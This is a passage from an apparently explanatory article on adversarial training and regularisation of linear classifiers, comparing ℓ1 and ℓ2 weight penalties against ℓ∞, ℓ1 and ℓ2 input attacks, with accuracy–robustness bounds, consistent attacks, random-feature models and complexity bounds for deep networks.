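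Equal protection worked well because a change of a given size matters most for features that vary little. Tanner and colleagues report that equal protection and protection inversely proportional to the variance in each direction were also effective on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

They also asked whether tuning an ℓ2 penalty could replace adversarial training. Even when they chose the penalty strength λ to minimise the standard error, that error still depended on the training budget, so tuning λ did not make up for a different budget. For small budgets, they approximated adversarial training by ordinary training with two penalties, one on a norm of the weights and one on its square. For an unweighted ℓ2 attack, both penalties depend only on the length of the weight vector, so a single ℓ2 penalty of suitable strength would give the same solution. The dependence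 on the budget therefore probably comes from effects the approximation leaves out, such as the attack's influence fading on examples with large margins.

### A signal spread over many inputs

The rule is most likely to fail for ℓ∞ attacks when the true weights are dense. Suppose there are 1,000 equal true weights and the rescaled budget is 0.2. A classifier with exactly these weights has no standard error and a boundary error of 16%. A classifier with a single non-zero weight has almost no boundary error, but its robust error is 49% because it misclassifies nearly half of all inputs even without an attack. An ℓ1 penalty strong enough to produce the second classifier would therefore cause far more error than the attack causes in the first.

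True weights drawn from a normal distribution, a common choice in this kind of model, are also dense. An ℓ1 penalty can still be the better choice when data are scarce, because the learner cannot find the true weights anyway and loses little accuracy by concentrating on a few inputs.

No penalty can avoid the conflict altogether. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, proved a lower limit on the sum of standard and robust loss for any predictor. For a linear predictor of a number under ℓ∞ attacks, with half the squared error as the loss, it is

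$$R_{\text{standard}}+R_{\text{robust}}\;\ge\;\tfrac16\,\varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2$$

where ε is the actual budget, without rescaling. With 784 equal weights of total length 1 and ε = 0.25, the sum is at least 8.2. If the inputs have variance 1 and there is no noise, always predicting zero gives a sum of 1.

Bahmani concludes that for uncorrelated inputs, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks much larger than 1/√d is impossible unless the data are very noisy. This holds for dense signals but not for sparse ones, where an ℓ1 penalty can help most. Bahmani takes 1/d as the largest possible value of ‖w‖₂²/‖w‖₁², but it is the smallest. The ratio ranges from 1/d when all the weights are equal to 1 when only one is non-zero.

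Some of the conflict comes from attacks that change the correct answer. In the example with 1,000 equal weights, the classifier is perfect, so every attack that flips its label also flips the true one. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, count only consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged. For a linear problem, such an attack must be at right angles to w⋆. They proved that one exists for an input x exactly when

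$$\varepsilon\,\min_{\mu}\|\hat w-\mu w_\star\|_*\;\ge\;|\hat w\cdot x|$$

The attacker can exploit only the part of the weights ŵ that no multiple of w⋆ accounts for. This part is zero for the perfect classifier, even though its weights have the largest ℓ1 norm possible for their ℓ2 norm. For ℓ2 attacks and noiseless labels, excluding inconsistent attacks is equivalent to multiplying the attack budget by the sine of the angle between ŵ and w⋆, which is 0.6 at an angle of 37°.

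The 2026 paper still recommends penalising the dual norm of ŵ, because this norm is an upper bound on the minimum in this condition. A designer can keep the norm small even though the true weights are unknown and the distance to them cannot be measured. In a dense problem, however, the penalty also shrinks weights that consistent attacks cannot exploit.

### Several attacks, or an unknown one

If the attacker can choose between two threat models, the damage is the larger of the two drops in the score. This maximum is itself a norm of the weights, so the bound still applies and the maximum is the matching penalty. Suppose the attacker may make either an ℓ∞ change of 0.1 or an ℓ1 change of 2. Classifier C has 20 weights of 0.224, which gives it the same ℓ2 norm as A and B.

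| Classifier | Drop under ℓ∞ attack | Drop under ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| A: one weight of 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B: 400 weights of 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |
| C: 20 weights of 0.224 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An input with a signed score of 1 is safe only with C. A penalty matched only to ℓ∞ attacks would lead to A, and one matched only to ℓ1 attacks would lead to B. The exact equations cover only one ℓp norm or one matrix at a time, so they do not show how well a combined penalty would perform after training on limited data.

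The rule can't be applied when the norm of the attack is unknown. A limit of W on the ℓ1 norm also limits every other ℓp norm to W, but the bound doesn't therefore justify using ℓ1 in every case. An ℓ1 limit must be at least 20 to allow B, and that limit also allows a single weight of 20, which would be disastrous under an ℓ1 attack. An ℓ2 limit of 1 allows B but no single weight above 1.

Tanner and colleagues' equal protection is a reasonable hedge if the designer knows the attack is some weighted form of ℓ2. The argument for it resembles Galloway and colleagues' case for weight decay when the attack is unpredictable. Either way, the designer still has to tune the strength of the defence, and the best strength depends on the attack used to measure the error.

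### Tuning the penalty and the training budget together

In 2024, Vilucchio and colleagues trained against the same budget that the attacker had at test time, which is not always best. Tanner and colleagues found that if the attack mostly affects directions at right angles to w⋆, larger training budgets keep helping until the boundary error is zero. If it mostly affects the direction of w⋆, there is a single best budget, and going beyond it raises the robust error.

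The 2026 paper tunes the training budget and the strength of the penalty together. Because the theory gives an exact error for each pair of values, a standard search algorithm can find the best pair without training any classifiers. The penalty is always ℓ2, whereas the 2024 paper optimises the penalty's norm and strength for a fixed training budget.

Tuning all three could well change the comparison between penalties. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks already shrinks the ℓ1 norm, and a larger training budget shrinks it further. In the earlier example with one bright pixel, gradient descent reached the same solution as coordinate descent when the budget was larger. An ℓ2 penalty with a larger training budget might therefore recover some of the advantage that the 2024 paper attributes to the ℓ1 penalty.

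### Random features and real images

The 2024 paper left non-linear models to future work. The 2026 paper takes a first step towards them with a latent variable model, in which the learner sees p features x = Fz plus noise, where z is a vector of d hidden variables. The attacker changes z. In the limit of large n, p and d, training a linear classifier on these features is equivalent to training only the second layer of a two-layer network whose first layer stays random.

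An attack changes the score through Fᵀθ, where θ is the vector of learned weights. The parts of θ that Fᵀ maps to zero add noise to the score, but an attacker cannot exploit them. The dual-norm rule therefore suggests penalising ‖Fᵀθ‖\* rather than the norm of θ. Nobody appears to have tested such a penalty, and the 2026 paper again uses ℓ2.

The paper's main finding about these models is that, with the penalty and training budget tuned, adding features lowered the robust error under consistent attacks but left the ordinary robust error about the same or slightly higher. In the limit of extremely many features, the error under consistent attacks starts to rise again. A two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units, with both layers trained on the same kind of artificial data, showed the same trends over the range tested.

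The researchers also used real images: zeros and ones from MNIST, and sandals and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. They converted the images to 784 random features and replaced the original labels with those of a linear classifier fitted to the features. The size of the model affected the errors much as predicted. These experiments used an ℓ2 penalty of fixed strength and a fixed training budget, so they do not test which penalty suits which attack.

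The evidence on which norm to penalise comes from experiments with other aims. Galloway and colleagues, who did not use adversarial training, found that an ℓ1 penalty did better than ℓ2 against ℓ∞ attacks on the handwritten 3s and 7s, as the rule predicts. Rice and colleagues found the reverse in an adversarially trained deep network, but they tried only a few penalty strengths. There is little reason to expect the rule to hold for a deep network's weights, because an ℓ1 penalty on every layer does not directly control the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. The closest counterparts of the rule for non-linear models are penalties on the dual norm of the input gradient and the total variation that Bungert and Schmitt describe.

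### Complexity bounds for deep networks

The Rademacher argument also becomes less informative in deep networks. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) notes that for linear classifiers, the attack adds an amount proportional to the norm of the weights. The known bounds for deep networks also grow with depth, width and the spread of the data, although larger networks are often more robust in practice.

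Chu's alternative takes the largest rise in loss that moving an input by a distance t can cause, as a function of t, and replaces this curve with the lowest concave curve above it. The resulting bound on the extra complexity due to the attack does not depend on depth, width or the spread of the data. But a related bound on the error on new data shrinks only as N^(−1/k) for N examples with k input values each. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, this factor is about 0.996, so the bound gives almost no information about how much the training data help.

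A bound on the gap between training and test error can also favour the wrong classifier. Wen, Li and Jia (2020) point out in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* that a classifier that gives every input the same answer has no gap. They derived a bound for deep networks that depends on the singular values of each layer's weight matrix, and trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 against increasingly strong attacks. Stronger attacks made the singular values within most layers more equal and narrowed the gap between training and test loss, but they also left more test images with nearly tied class scores, and accuracy on clean images fell.
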